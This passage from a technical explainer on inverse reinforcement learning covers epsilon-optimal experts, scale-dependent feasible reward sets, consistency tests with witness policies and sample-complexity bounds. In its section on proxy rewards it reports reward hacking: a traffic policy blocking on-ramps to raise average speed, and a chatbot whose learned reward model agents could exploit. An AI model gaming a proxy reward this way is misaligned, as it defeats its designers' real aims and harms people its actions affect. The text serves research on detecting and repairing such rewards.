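Every policy's return under r_θ is θ times its return under r, plus the same constant. The policies keep their order, from best to worst, but every difference between them shrinks by the factor θ, including the expert's gap:

SubOpt(r_θ, d_E) = θ · SubOpt(r, d_E).

If r has a gap above ε, multiplying r by θ = ε / SubOpt(r, d_E) reduces the gap to exactly ε without changing how r ranks the policies. So for any ε above 0, R_ε contains a reward for every possible ranking of the policies, including the one that puts the expert last.

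For example, take x = 0.2 and y = −1, so B is better on ordinary days and A is much better in storms. The courier's gap is 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, far above ε = 0.01. Multiplying both differences by 0.0505 gives x ≈ 0.0101 and y ≈ −0.0505. The gap is then 0.01, so this scaled-down reward is in the set. An agent that maximises it behaves as it would under the original, taking B on every ordinary day. Under the true values x = −0.5 and y = 0.2, that agent's gap is 0.497.

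In the square, a reward's direction from the centre gives its ranking, as far as these two differences decide it, and its distance from the centre gives its size. At ε = 0, the plausible directions fill a quarter of the circle. For any positive ε, the plausible set includes a small neighbourhood of the centre, so it contains rewards in every direction. The shares in the table rise gradually only because rewards with the same ranking but different sizes are counted separately.

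A reward can therefore be in R_ε because the expert does well under it, or because the choice of policy hardly matters under it. The set still contains the true reward if the assumption holds, but membership alone is not evidence that a reward ranks policies correctly.

### What the usual normalisations do

Limiting the size of rewards does not prevent them from being shrunk. Lazzati and colleagues allow rewards from −1 to 1, as do Kim and colleagues in the 2024 program, and every reward in that range can be shrunk towards zero without leaving it. The 2024 paper notes that r = 0 satisfies its program however small the slack is. A positive lower bound on the gap does not help either, because a reward under which the expert ranks last can still be shrunk until its gap falls within the permitted range.

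Kim and colleagues (2026) require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. This rules out the zero reward and scaling a reward down, but it still allows mixing a reward with a constant one. With n state-action pairs, a constant reward of 1/n per pair sums to 1, and so does any weighted average of it with another normalised reward.

The courier's bad ranking also becomes admissible this way. One reward with x = 0.2 and y = −1 gives 0 for A and 0.2 for B on ordinary days, and 1 for A and 0 for B in storms. Dividing by the sum, 1.2, gives a gap of 0.165. A mixture of about 6% of this reward and 94% of the constant reward 0.25 gives roughly 0.235, 0.245, 0.285 and 0.235. These numbers sum to 1, the gap is 0.01, and the policies keep their original ranking. Kim and colleagues point out that the constant reward satisfies their constraints, and call it degenerate. Rewards close to it are harder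 to notice because they still rank one policy as best, and it may be the wrong one.

Fixing the sum also lets some rewards satisfy the constraint regardless of who the demonstrator is. A reward whose largest entry is 0.1 cannot give any policy a normalised return above 0.1, so no expert can have a gap above 0.1 under it. In the grid world, where Kim and colleagues set ε to 0.1, any reward spread evenly over ten or more of the 2,000 state-action pairs would therefore satisfy the constraint.

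Shaping also changes the sum. Dividing the courier's rewards of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 by their sum gave a gap of about 0.0012. Subtracting 0.4 from the rewards of both routes on ordinary days and 0.1 from both in storms is a form of shaping, but it cuts the sum from 1.7 to 0.7, which raises the gap to about 0.0029. An observer with ε = 0.002 would therefore keep the original rewards and reject the shaped ones.

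These difficulties do not arise when the expert is exactly optimal. At ε = 0, either all positive multiples of a reward are feasible or none are, so a normalisation only has to pick one multiple and exclude the trivial rewards. Kamoutsi and colleagues add a linear constraint to their problem to do this. When ε is positive, the choice of scale affects which rankings look plausible.

### The relative gap

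A natural remedy is to measure the expert's loss against the amount at stake. The relative gap divides the suboptimality gap by the difference between the best and worst achievable returns under the same reward:

relative gap = SubOpt(r, d_E) / (max over d of Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) − min over d of Σ r(s, a) d(s, a)).

The relative gap is 0 if the expert is optimal and 1 if no policy is worse. Scaling the reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number, while shaping and adding a constant change neither, so none of the three affects the relative gap. If every policy has the same return, the relative gap is 0/0, and the observer has to exclude such rewards explicitly.

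The gap and the relative gap can differ greatly. In an experiment in their 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues set the true reward to 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other in each of ten states. A policy that always takes the worse action has a gap of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a relative gap of 1.

For the courier, the difference between the best and worst returns is 0.99|x| + 0.01|y|. For the bad reward, with x = 0.2 and y = −1, the gap is 0.198 and the difference is 0.208, so the relative gap is about 0.95, and shrinking the reward does not change it. For the true reward, with x = −0.5 and y = 0.2, the relative gap is 0.002/0.497 ≈ 0.004. A threshold of 0.01 on the relative gap therefore keeps the true reward and rejects the bad one at every scale.

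The same threshold also restores some information about storms. When A is better on ordinary days, the condition becomes y ≤ −x, so B can be better in storms by at most as much as A is better on ordinary days. This leaves about 38% of the square, compared with 50% when the limit of 0.01 applies to the ordinary gap. It also excludes the reward under which B prevents a crash and A saves a minute, because the relative gap there is about 0.91. But the constraint is still weak for rare states. If storms came on one day in a thousand, the limit on y would be about ten times as high.

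When the error is measured relative to the range of possible rewards, the set of plausible rewards need not be convex. Suppose a courier has four routes and always takes A. One reward function assigns 0.9, 0, 0.9 and 1 to routes A, B, C and D, and another assigns 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 1. Under both, A falls 0.1 short of the best route, and the best and worst routes differ by 1, so the relative gap is 0.1. The average of the two functions gives 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 and 1. A still falls short by 0.1, but the best and worst routes now differ by only 0.55, so the relative gap rises to 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.18. With a threshold of 0.1, both original functions are therefore plausible but their average is not.

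A single linear program can therefore no longer describe the whole set, though a collection of them can. Let ρ be the threshold on the relative gap, and fix one policy, with occupancy d⁻, as a candidate for the worst. The condition

(1 − ρ) · (best return) + ρ · (return of d⁻) ≤ expert's return

is convex in r, and the upper limit v turns it into linear inequalities as before. A reward that doesn't make all policies equal has a relative gap of at most ρ exactly when it satisfies this condition for some deterministic d⁻. The full set is the union of these pieces, and there are as many pieces as deterministic policies, which brings back the problem of the long list. An observer who already knows a very poor policy could use just the piece that belongs to it, and would miss some plausible rewards.

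Another option is to keep the ordinary gap and add a linear constraint that the expert must beat some known poor policy by at least a margin m. Kim and colleagues place such constraints on pairs of demonstrators and prove that this guarantees a minimum difference between the best and worst returns. If the pair is the expert and a poor policy, that difference is at least the expert's gap plus m, so the relative gap is at most ε/(ε + m), or about 0.09 for ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1. The set stays convex and excludes the shrunken rewards, but the observer has to know m in the same units as the reward.

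The relative gap also has a weakness, because it depends on how bad the worst policy is. Suppose a courier can take only route A, which earns 0.90, or route B, which earns 0.95. A courier who takes A has a relative gap of 1. If the courier could also throw the parcel away, for a reward of 0, the relative gap for taking A would fall to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, even though the courier's behaviour and the value of the two routes would be the same.

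## How is a candidate reward tested against the demonstrations?

An observer rarely needs the whole ε-feasible set. Usually someone has proposed one particular reward, which an engineer wrote or an algorithm learned, and the observer wants to know whether the expert could have been pursuing it. The consistency test answers with a short argument:

- Under the true reward r*, no policy beats the expert by more than ε.
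- Under the candidate r, some policy beats the expert by more than ε.
- So r is not r*.

A candidate reward r fails the test if some policy, called a witness policy, beats the expert by more than ε under r. Suppose an engineer proposes that the courier's rewards are 0.5 for route A and 0.6 for route B on ordinary days, and 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B in storms. The courier always takes A, which earns 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.499 under this candidate. Always taking B would earn 0.596, which is 0.097 more. With ε = 0.01, always taking B is a witness policy, so the candidate fails.

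The argument is valid, so any doubt must concern its premises. The premise about r* is the ε-optimality assumption itself, which cannot be confirmed from a log without rewards. This assumption compares the expert with every policy in the observer's model of the environment, including policies the expert could not have followed. If the model lets a policy react to weather that the real courier discovers only after setting out, the courier's gap includes the reward lost by not having a forecast. The observer then has to raise ε to cover that loss, or compare the courier only with policies that also lack the forecast.

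The claim about r can be checked by calculation, but both returns must be computed for the same environment, starting distribution and discount factor. If a witness does well in a simulator with no traffic lights on route B, that does not show that it would do well in the courier's city.

This conclusion depends on the scale of r. If the engineer divides all four rewards by ten, the largest lead falls to 0.0099 and the candidate passes.

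A witness also gives a lower bound on the candidate's error. Suppose the witness leads the expert by m under r. Under r* it can lead by at most ε. Each lead is the sum, over state-action pairs, of the reward times the difference between the witness's and the expert's occupancy measures. The absolute values of those differences add up to at most 2, so r and r* must differ by at least (m − ε)/2 at some pair that the witness and the expert visit with different frequencies. For the engineer's candidate, at least one of the four rewards must be wrong by at least about 0.04.

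The same witness can rule out many rewards. Always taking B beats the courier by 0.99x + 0.01y, where x and y are again B's advantages on ordinary days and in storms. It therefore rules out every reward for which that sum exceeds ε. An observer with many candidate rewards can save each witness and try the saved ones before searching for new ones.

### Proving a failure and proving a pass

A witness need not be the best policy. Under the engineer's candidate, the best policy takes B on ordinary days and A in storms, and earns 0.598. Always taking B earns slightly less but is enough to reject the candidate, and checking this rejection requires only two returns.

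Proving that a candidate passes is harder, because the observer must show that no policy beats the expert by more than ε. Trying policies one by one cannot show this, so the observer needs an upper bound on the best return. Any v that satisfies the Bellman inequalities of the linear program gives such a bound.

A crude limit can be enough to show that a reward passes. The courier's true rewards are 0.9 and 0.4 on ordinary days and 0.1 and 0.3 in storms, and ε = 0.01. We can set v to 0.9 on ordinary days and, without checking the storm rewards, to the maximum of 1 in storms. The average of v is then 0.901, only 0.009 above the courier's return of 0.892, so the reward passes. If we set v to 1 in both kinds of weather, the limit is 0.108 above the courier's return. This gap is larger than ε, so that limit doesn't show whether the reward passes or fails.

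The test therefore has three possible results. The return of the best policy found so far, minus the expert's return, is a lower bound on the expert's gap. The limit from v, minus the expert's return, is an upper bound. The candidate fails if the lower bound exceeds ε and passes if the upper bound is at most ε. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. In a small environment with known transition probabilities, solving the linear program makes the two bounds equal.

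In a large environment, the observer may have only an approximate value function u from reinforcement learning, which will violate some of the Bellman inequalities. If the worst violation is κ, adding κ/(1 − γ) to u in every state makes them all hold and raises the normalised limit by κ. But κ must bound the violation at every state-action pair, including those not seen in training, so a small average error on the training data isn't enough.

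For this reason, a pass in a large environment often means only that a search found no witness. A weak optimiser can pass a reward that should fail. But it cannot reject a reward that should pass, as long as the observer knows both returns exactly, because a large enough lead counts however the optimiser found it. (Returns estimated from a finite log weaken this guarantee.)

An optimiser can miss the best return even in a tiny environment. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. Agents trained directly on the true reward reached a median return of 8.54 over five runs. Agents trained on an imperfect proxy, with a penalty for departing from a reference policy's behaviour, reached 9.17 under the same true reward. An observer who used direct training to estimate the best return would have underestimated it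 by at least 0.63, and would have underestimated the gap between it and any demonstrator's return by the same amount.

### Reward compatibility

Lazzati and colleagues build a whole framework on this comparison. Their measure of how badly a reward fits, which they call (non)compatibility, is the suboptimality gap in their units. If the observer knows that the expert's gap lies in a range [L, U], the measure becomes the distance from the gap to that range:

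min over x in [L, U] of |SubOpt(r, d_E) − x|.

With L = 0.02 and U = 0.05, for example, gaps of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.09 score 0.01, 0 and 0.04.

Inference then becomes a yes-or-no classification. The user submits a reward and a threshold Δ, and the algorithm returns "true" if the score is at most Δ and "false" otherwise. The consistency test uses the range [0, ε] and Δ = 0. Using the plain gap as the score with Δ = ε gives the same answers. A range of [0, U] with threshold Δ accepts gaps up to U + Δ, so a user who sets both U and Δ to cover the same error allows for it twice. If Δ is at least L, the lower bound has no effect.

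One reason for classifying rewards is that the feasible set contains infinitely many, so no algorithm can list them all. Another is that a single unseen choice can change the set completely. In an example from one of their proofs, an episode starts in one of S equally likely states and ends after a choice between two actions. In every state, one action gives a reward of θ, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and the other gives 0. If the expert always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the other action in just one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. To learn the feasible set, the observer would therefore have to see what the expert does in every state. But for positive θ, that one choice changes the gap between the expert's expected return and the best possible return by only θ/S, which is at most 0.001 with 1,000 states.

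The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment. When a user submits a reward, it estimates the best possible return from the exploration data and the expert's return from the demonstrations. It then subtracts the expert's return from the best return and compares the difference with the threshold. It can reuse the same exploration data for every reward submitted later.

The framework also includes a version that divides the expert's return by the best return. Rescaling the reward doesn't change this ratio, but adding a constant does, and a large constant pushes the ratio towards 1 for any expert. Two of the paper's reasons for preferring the difference are that most of the literature uses it and that it is easier to analyse.

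Suppose an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup, and ε = 0.05. A candidate reward that values the muffin at 0.99, the cake at 1 and the soup at 0 passes, because the muffin is only 0.01 below the best option. A candidate that values the muffin at 0, the cake at 1 and the soup at 0 fails, because the gap is 1. The true reward puts the muffin at most 0.05 below the cake, so the rejected candidate must be wrong by at least 0.475 about the muffin or the cake.

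In a second example, the muffin is still worth 0.99, but the cake is now worth 0 and the soup 1. The gap is again 0.01, so the two rewards get the same score, although an agent maximising the second would eat soup instead of cake. Lazzati and colleagues consider this the right result, because an expert who always eats the muffin reveals nothing about how the cake compares with the soup. Under the ε assumption, neither can be better than the muffin by more than ε, but either could be much worse.

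An agent trained on a reward that passes the test can still behave badly. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows this using a version of the example with different numbers and a known true reward, which is 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A candidate that assigns them 0.99, −1 and 1 has a gap of only 0.01, but an agent that maximises it eats the soup, the worst possible choice under the true reward. The paper concludes that ruling out such candidates requires further information, such as the expert's preferences between other options.

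### When a pass means little

A constant reward fits every expert, so asking whether any reward fits the demonstrations is informative only if the class of rewards excludes trivial ones.

Suppose the expert in the two-action construction takes the action that pays θ in exactly half of the states. Its gap is then |θ|/2, so any θ between −2ε and 2ε passes, including θ = 0. If the observer restricts θ beforehand to 1 or −1, the gap is 0.5 for both values, and neither passes when ε is below 0.5. The observer then learns that the expert is far from optimal or that the true reward lies outside the class, perhaps because it depends on the state as well as the action.

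Something similar can happen when rewards are weighted sums of known features. Lazzati and colleagues proved in 2024 that the zero reward can be the only such reward that makes the expert exactly optimal. This happens when no choice of weights separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the actions it avoids. An algorithm that reports success because it found a feasible reward may have found only the zero reward.

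A simple safeguard against nearly constant rewards is to repeat the test with a deliberately poor policy in the expert's place. When the engineer divided the courier's rewards by ten, the candidate passed with a gap of 0.0099. A courier who chose routes by tossing a coin would have a gap of about 0.005 under the same rewards. Since the candidate would pass more easily with this courier than with the real one, its pass with the real courier is not evidence in its favor.

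A larger ε also makes passing the test less informative. Every reward with values between 0 and 1 passes once ε reaches 1, and may pass at a smaller ε.

### When a trained policy outscores the experts

Engineers often run half of the consistency test unintentionally. They write a proxy reward (a measurable stand-in for what they want), train a policy on it and find that the policy scores far higher than skilled people. The policy is a potential witness. If its lead exceeds ε, the proxy is wrong, the people were not ε-optimal, or both.

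The lead alone doesn't determine which assumption is wrong. Chess programs beat grandmasters by a wide margin, but winning is still the aim of chess. Suppose an observer initially gives the proxy an 80% chance of being right and the experts a 90% chance of being ε-optimal, and treats the two as independent. The lead rules out the case where both are true, which had a probability of 72%. If the lead was equally likely in all the remaining cases, the probability that the proxy is right falls to 29%, and the probability that the experts are ε-optimal falls to 64%. The proxy's probability falls further because it started lower.

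Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars regulate the flow of human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. A policy trained on the proxy learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Cars already on the motorway moved freely, which raised the average speed, while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

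The paper reports true returns in this and four other environments. The reference policy in each is a plausible existing way of doing the task, such as a standard model of human driving. Each environment measures returns in its own units, and the values are medians over five training runs.

| Environment | Reference policy | Policy trained on the proxy | Best policy found | Reference policy's gap is at least |
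|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 | 1,350 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 9.61 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 | 29,200 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 0.57 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 3.31 |

In all five, optimising the proxy produced a policy that was much worse than the reference policy under the true reward, so the proxy was wrong. But the reference policies were not optimal. An observer who assumed that the model of human driving was within 1,000 of the best possible return would have rejected the true reward, because a policy trained on it beat the model by 1,350. The gaps in the last column are lower bounds, because better policies may exist. For the chatbot, the "true" reward is a larger learned reward model, which agents could also exploit.

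The test is also hard to apply when ε and the proxy are in different units. Here ε is an allowance for lost commuting time, while the proxy measures average speed, so the engineer would have to convert the proxy into the units of ε to apply the test strictly. Without that conversion, a large lead in average speed is still a reason to inspect how the witness gets its score. In this case, anyone who watches the traffic simulation can see the queues on the ramps.

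Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turn this inspection into a procedure. They train a policy on the proxy, pair its runs with runs of a reference policy and ask a person which run in each pair is better. They then learn a correction to add to the proxy. They keep the correction close to zero for pairs the proxy already ranks correctly. For the other pairs, they favour lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's, because most known failures come from rewards that are too high. The cycle then repeats with the corrected reward. The human judgements provide evidence about whether the witness is really better, which the outscoring argument lacks.

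### How the test differs from definitions of reward hacking

On the ramps, a policy did well on the proxy and badly on the true reward, which is called reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues define it relative to a reference policy. The proxy must first be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for that proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

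The engineer's original candidate for the courier meets both conditions. The courier always takes route A, for which the true rewards are 0.9 and 0.1 and the candidate's are 0.5 and 0.4. With only two values in the same order, the correlation is exactly 1. But an agent that maximises the candidate takes B on ordinary days, which lowers the true return by 0.495. The correlation leaves out the rewards for B because the courier never takes that route. The consistency test rejects the candidate because it includes those rewards.

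However, failing the test is not the same as being open to hacking. After the engineer divides the rewards by ten, the candidate passes the test but leads to the same bad policy. A candidate can also fail the test but lead to the best policy under the true reward. Suppose one gives A and B the correct rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 on ordinary days, but 0 and 1 in storms. Because it exaggerates the stakes in storms, the courier's gap under it is 0.01, so it fails if ε = 0.005. Yet an agent that maximises it takes A on ordinary days and B in storms, which is the best policy under the true reward.

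Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a proxy is misspecified if its optimal policy falls short of the best possible true return. A reward under which A is always better than B is misspecified by this standard, because its optimal policy falls short by 0.002. That policy is the courier's own, so the reward does not lead to hacking and passes the consistency test with a gap of zero.

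Both definitions require the true return of the optimised policy, which the observer doesn't know. The consistency test uses only returns under the candidate reward, but it assumes the expert is nearly optimal. The definition from Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't assume this, so it still applies when the reference policy is mediocre.

### Checking a reward against known earnings

Sometimes the observer knows roughly how much reward is achievable but not what earns it. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) uses that rough figure to check a learned reward from the opposite side. The agent knows how the environment works and receives rewards as it acts, but the rewards depend on what it has done before. In one example, it receives 10 for finding a map, then 70 for hiring a guide, 95 for collecting a treasure and 180 for selling it to a jeweller. The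 agent learns a model of these rewards by trying sequences of steps.

A domain expert also supplies a long-run value that a good strategy should be able to reach. If the best strategy under the learned model would earn less than this, the model must be missing something. For instance, a model without the jeweller's payment would predict 175 for the treasure hunt instead of 355. When the model falls short, the agent acts at random until it finds a sequence of rewards inconsistent with the model, then resumes learning from there.

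The consistency test rejects a reward when its best return is too far above the expert's return under it, whereas the check by Rens and colleagues rejects a reward when its best return is too far below a return known to be achievable. This reverses the evidence needed to pass or reject a reward. In their check, one policy that reaches the known return is enough for the reward to pass, while rejecting it requires an upper bound on the return of every policy. A weak optimiser can therefore cause a correct reward to be rejected, although in this setting that only leads to some unnecessary exploration.

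An observer who knows that the courier's true return is at least 0.89 can use both checks. The engineer's candidate fails the earnings check whatever the value of ε, since its best return is 0.598, and dividing the candidate by ten lowers that return further. However, a candidate can pass both checks with ε = 0.01 and still lead an agent that maximises it to take the wrong route on every ordinary day. One such candidate assigns 0.89 to A and 0.90 to B on ordinary days, and 0.89 to both in storms, so its best return is 0.8999 and the courier's gap is 0.0099.

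## How reliable is the test when it is run on a finite log?

In practice, the observer has to estimate both returns in the consistency test. The expert's return can be estimated from the log, but estimating the best return requires knowledge of the environment, because it depends on what every available action leads to, including actions the expert never took.

### Averaging the expert's return

The observer can estimate the expert's return under a candidate reward without a model of the environment. For each recorded run, the observer sums the discounted rewards and multiplies by 1 − γ to normalise the sum, then averages the results over the runs. If the recording stops after T steps, the missing rewards can change the normalised return by at most γᵀ, which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.9 and T = 50.

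Chance usually causes a larger error. If n independent runs have returns between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the expected return by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Setting this bound to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). An observer who tests M candidates can keep all M averages within t of their expected values with at least 95% probability by allowing each a 5%/M chance of error, which increases t to √(ln(40M) / (2n)).

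| Recorded runs | Error for one fixed reward | Error for 1,000 rewards together |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 18,400 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 53,000 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

By this bound, 1,000 runs are too few to test consistency at ε = 0.01, because the possible error in the expert's return alone is more than four times ε. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes about 18,400 runs. Adding candidates increases the required number of runs much less than tightening the precision does, because that number grows only with the logarithm of M.

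The observer can bound the error for every reward at once. The error is largest for some reward whose entries are all 0 or 1, so it is enough to bound the error for those rewards. Lazzati and colleagues use this argument in their own units. In a grid with 400 states, a deterministic expert visits at most 400 state-action pairs, so there are at most 2⁴⁰⁰ such rewards to consider. Keeping the error within 0.01 for all of them takes about 1.4 million runs.

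Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the returns, and much of the variation in the courier's returns is due to the weather. An observer who knows the environment can remove that variation by averaging losses instead of returns, where the loss for each recorded choice is V*(s) − Q*(s, a) under the candidate. By the error-budget formula, the expected value of the normalised discounted sum of these losses over a run is the expert's gap. Under the courier's true rewards, the loss is 0 on an ordinary day and 0.2 in a storm. This range is a fifth as wide as the range of the returns, so estimating the gap to within 0.01 takes about 740 trips instead of 18,400. In longer tasks this reduction is not guaranteed, because the losses in a single run can add up to more than 1.

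All of these figures leave out any error in the best return.

### CATY-IRL step by step

CATY-IRL is for an observer who has a fixed expert log but can still explore the environment, for instance in a simulator. It first explores widely enough to estimate the best return under any reward a user may submit later. Once a user submits a reward, it averages the expert's return over the log, estimates the transition probabilities from the exploration data, and finds the best return in this estimated environment. In a small environment, it finds the best return by working backwards from the last step, choosing the best action at each step given what follows. Finally, it compares the difference between the two estimated returns with a threshold.

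If each of the two estimates is within α/2 of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ/2, then the estimated gap is within α of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ.

The table gives the amount of data that guarantees this, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors. The environment has S states and K actions, and episodes last H steps. In a linear environment, the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of F known features.

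| Setting | Expert runs | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Small environment, all rewards | H³SK log(1/δ) / α² | H³SK (S + log(1/δ)) / α² |
| Small environment, M rewards named in advance | H² log(M/δ) / α² | H³SK · M log(M/δ) / α² |
| Linear environment, all rewards | H³F log(1/δ) / α² | H⁵F (F + log(1/δ)) / α² |

Halving α multiplies every entry by four. The powers of H matter less than they appear to, because returns here are sums over H steps. An error of 0.01 per step corresponds to α = 0.01H, and substituting this value cancels two of the powers of H.

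The method in the second row needs less exploration only when the list of candidate rewards is short. It explores separately for each reward and does not have to learn every transition probability well. With 400 states and δ = 0.05, and ignoring constants, a single reward takes less than a hundredth of the exploration needed to cover all rewards. Beyond about 57 candidates, covering all rewards at once requires less exploration in total. In the linear case, the bound does not depend on the number of states, so the guarantee extends to environments with infinitely many states.

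In small environments, no algorithm can do much better than CATY-IRL. Lazzati and colleagues proved in 2024 that covering all rewards takes at least on the order of H³SK(S + log(1/δ))/α² exploration episodes in the worst case, and CATY-IRL matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. They proved it for exactly optimal experts, but it also holds for ε-optimal experts, because an algorithm that can estimate the gap of every ε-optimal expert can also do so for optimal ones.

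CATY-IRL estimates the two returns from separate data, so chance differences between the data sets affect the estimated gap. Suppose 1.3% of days in the courier's log had storms, compared with 0.7% in the exploration data. Under the true rewards, the courier's estimated return is 0.8896 and the estimated best return is 0.8958. The estimated gap is therefore 0.0062, about three times the true gap of 0.002. An observer with ε = 0.005 who ignored sampling error would reject the true rewards.

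### Two thresholds

The observer can avoid this mistake by rejecting a candidate only when its estimated gap exceeds ε + α, provided the estimates are accurate to within α. The true reward's gap is at most ε, so its estimated gap is at most ε + α, and the observer does not reject it. However, the observer also accepts some candidates whose actual gaps are between ε and ε + 2α.

An observer who worries more about accepting bad candidates can lower the threshold to ε − α, so that every accepted candidate has a true gap of at most ε. But this threshold can exclude the true reward, and it is guaranteed to accept a candidate only if the candidate's true gap is at most ε − 2α. With both thresholds, a candidate passes if its estimated gap is at most ε − α, fails if that gap exceeds ε + α, and otherwise needs more data.

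With 1,000 runs, a known environment and ε = 0.01, the thresholds for a single candidate are 0.053 and −0.033. The engineer's candidate for the courier has a gap of 0.099, so its estimated gap is at least 0.056, and it fails even the upper threshold. If the engineer halves all the rewards, the gap falls to 0.0495 and the result at that threshold depends on which runs happened to be recorded. A candidate passes the lower threshold only if its estimated gap is negative, which can occur only if the recorded runs went better than the expert's average. The lower threshold is certain to accept even a candidate with a gap of zero only if α is at most ε/2, which takes about 74,000 runs when ε = 0.01.

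These thresholds apply to the plain gap. In the version of reward compatibility where the user enters the range [0, ε], every gap up to ε scores zero. No score can be negative, so lowering the threshold from 0 to −α rejects everything.

A threshold of ε + 0.043 keeps the true reward r* with 95% probability, however many other candidates the observer tests, because the error bound has to hold only for r*. The observer doesn't need to know r* for this bound to apply, since r* does not depend on which runs were recorded. A claim about all 1,000 candidates, such as that every accepted one has a small gap, requires the larger error of 0.073.

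Neither figure applies to a reward that an algorithm has learned from the same log. Suppose that, in a large environment where no state occurs twice, the learned reward is 1 for every recorded state-action pair and 0 for everything else. The expert's estimated return is then close to 1, so the reward passes the test easily, but the same expert would receive almost no reward on new runs. Learning the reward from one part of the log and testing it on the rest is a simple way to guard against this.

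### Why testing is easier than recovering the whole set

Lazzati and colleagues prove that recovering the feasible set can require at least S observations of the expert, one for each state. This holds even if the expert is deterministic, the environment is linear and the observer can ask what the expert does in any state.

The proof uses the earlier task with S starting states and actions with reward θ or 0, where a single deviation by the expert leaves only θ = 0 feasible. An observer who has made fewer than S queries has missed at least one state, so they cannot rule out a deviation there. The feasible sets with and without the deviation are a fixed distance apart, so no answer can be close to both. The observer must then be wrong at least half the time for either the expert who deviates or the one who does not.

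Linearity doesn't help because it relates the rewards and transitions of different states, but not the expert's choices in them. The 2024 paper confirms that the obstacle is not knowing the expert's policy. An observer who already knows the policy can recover the feasible set in a linear environment by exploring, at the same rate as in the table, without any dependence on S.

A second theorem extends the result to experts with a known bound on their gap, using the same task. If the expert always takes the first action, the ε-feasible set contains every θ from −ε to 1. If the expert deviates in one state, the set runs from −εS/(S − 1) to Sε or 1, whichever is smaller. With ε = 0.01 and 50 states, the upper limits are 1 and 0.5. With 1,000 states, both upper limits are 1 and the lower limits are −0.01 and about −0.01001, so an observer would have to check every state only if they needed to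 know θ to five decimal places. The theorem is still correct, because it concerns algorithms that can reach any accuracy the user asks for, but in this example allowing the expert a small error removes most of the practical difficulty.

Testing one reward avoids the problem at every ε, because an unseen state affects the gap only in proportion to how often it occurs. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country as for a city. The advantage matters less in small environments, where visiting every state is practical and existing algorithms recover the feasible set using a number of samples that grows at most quadratically in S.

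### Logs with no further access to the environment

The observer often cannot explore because mistakes would be dangerous, as in a hospital or on a road. Even an infinitely long log may then leave the best return unknown.

Lazzati and colleagues show this with a two-step task. The expert's first action always leads to state 1. The other action, which nobody has tried, leads to state 1 in one version of the environment and to state 2 in another. A candidate reward assigns 1 to the starting state, 0 to state 1 and 1 to state 2, so the expert's total reward is 1. In the first version no policy does better, so the gap is 0. In the second, the untried action gives a total of 2, so the gap is 1. The log is the same in both versions. The courier's problem doesn't have this difficulty, because each trip ends after one choice and the candidate already specifies the reward for route B.

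Their solution is to compute the smallest and largest gaps across all environments that agree with the data, called the best-case and worst-case gaps. Whatever the untried actions do, the candidate fails if the best-case gap exceeds ε and passes if the worst-case gap is at most ε. In the two-step example the gaps are 0 and 1, so the data are inconclusive for any ε below 1. A rejection now requires a stronger witness policy, one that beats the expert by more than ε in every environment consistent with the data.

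CATY-OFF-IRL computes these gaps in small environments. It takes the expert's log and a second log from another policy, which may explore more. It averages the expert's return as before and uses the second log to estimate where the recorded actions lead. Then it plans backwards twice. The optimistic plan assumes that every unrecorded action leads to the most valuable next state, which makes the best return as high as possible and so gives the worst-case gap. The pessimistic plan assumes the least valuable next state instead and gives the best-case gap.

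Both estimates are within α of the correct gaps with probability 1 − δ if the second log has on the order of

H⁴ (S + log(1/δ)) log(1/δ) / (α² q)

episodes, plus enough to record every action the second policy ever takes. Here q is the lowest frequency with which that policy visits any state-action pair that it visits at all, counting each time step separately. A small q makes the guarantee expensive. If a second courier tried B in 1% of storms, q would be 0.0001, and recording that choice even once with 95% probability would take about 30,000 trips. If the second courier never took B in storms, q would be higher, but the data would not cover that choice at all. In a task with several steps, this could widen the range between the best-case and worst-case gaps.

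To allow for sampling error as well, the observer can fail a candidate if its estimated best-case gap exceeds ε + α and pass it if its estimated worst-case gap is at most ε − α.

*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) developed the same idea earlier for exactly optimal, deterministic experts. Its PIRLO algorithm sorts rewards into those that are almost certainly feasible, those that are almost certainly infeasible, and those for which the data are inconclusive. For each recorded action, it considers every set of transition probabilities close enough to the observed frequencies. For unrecorded actions, it allows nearly any transition. A reward counts as almost certainly feasible only if the expert is optimal under all of these transition probabilities. The paper proposes the procedure as a sanity check for rewards that other algorithms produce, and tries it on highway driving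 data.

The test needs less data from the expert when the expert is exactly optimal. One observation shows what a deterministic expert does in a state, so the log only has to include every state the expert visits, and its required length does not depend on α. The factor 1/α² comes from measuring a small loss instead of ruling out any loss.
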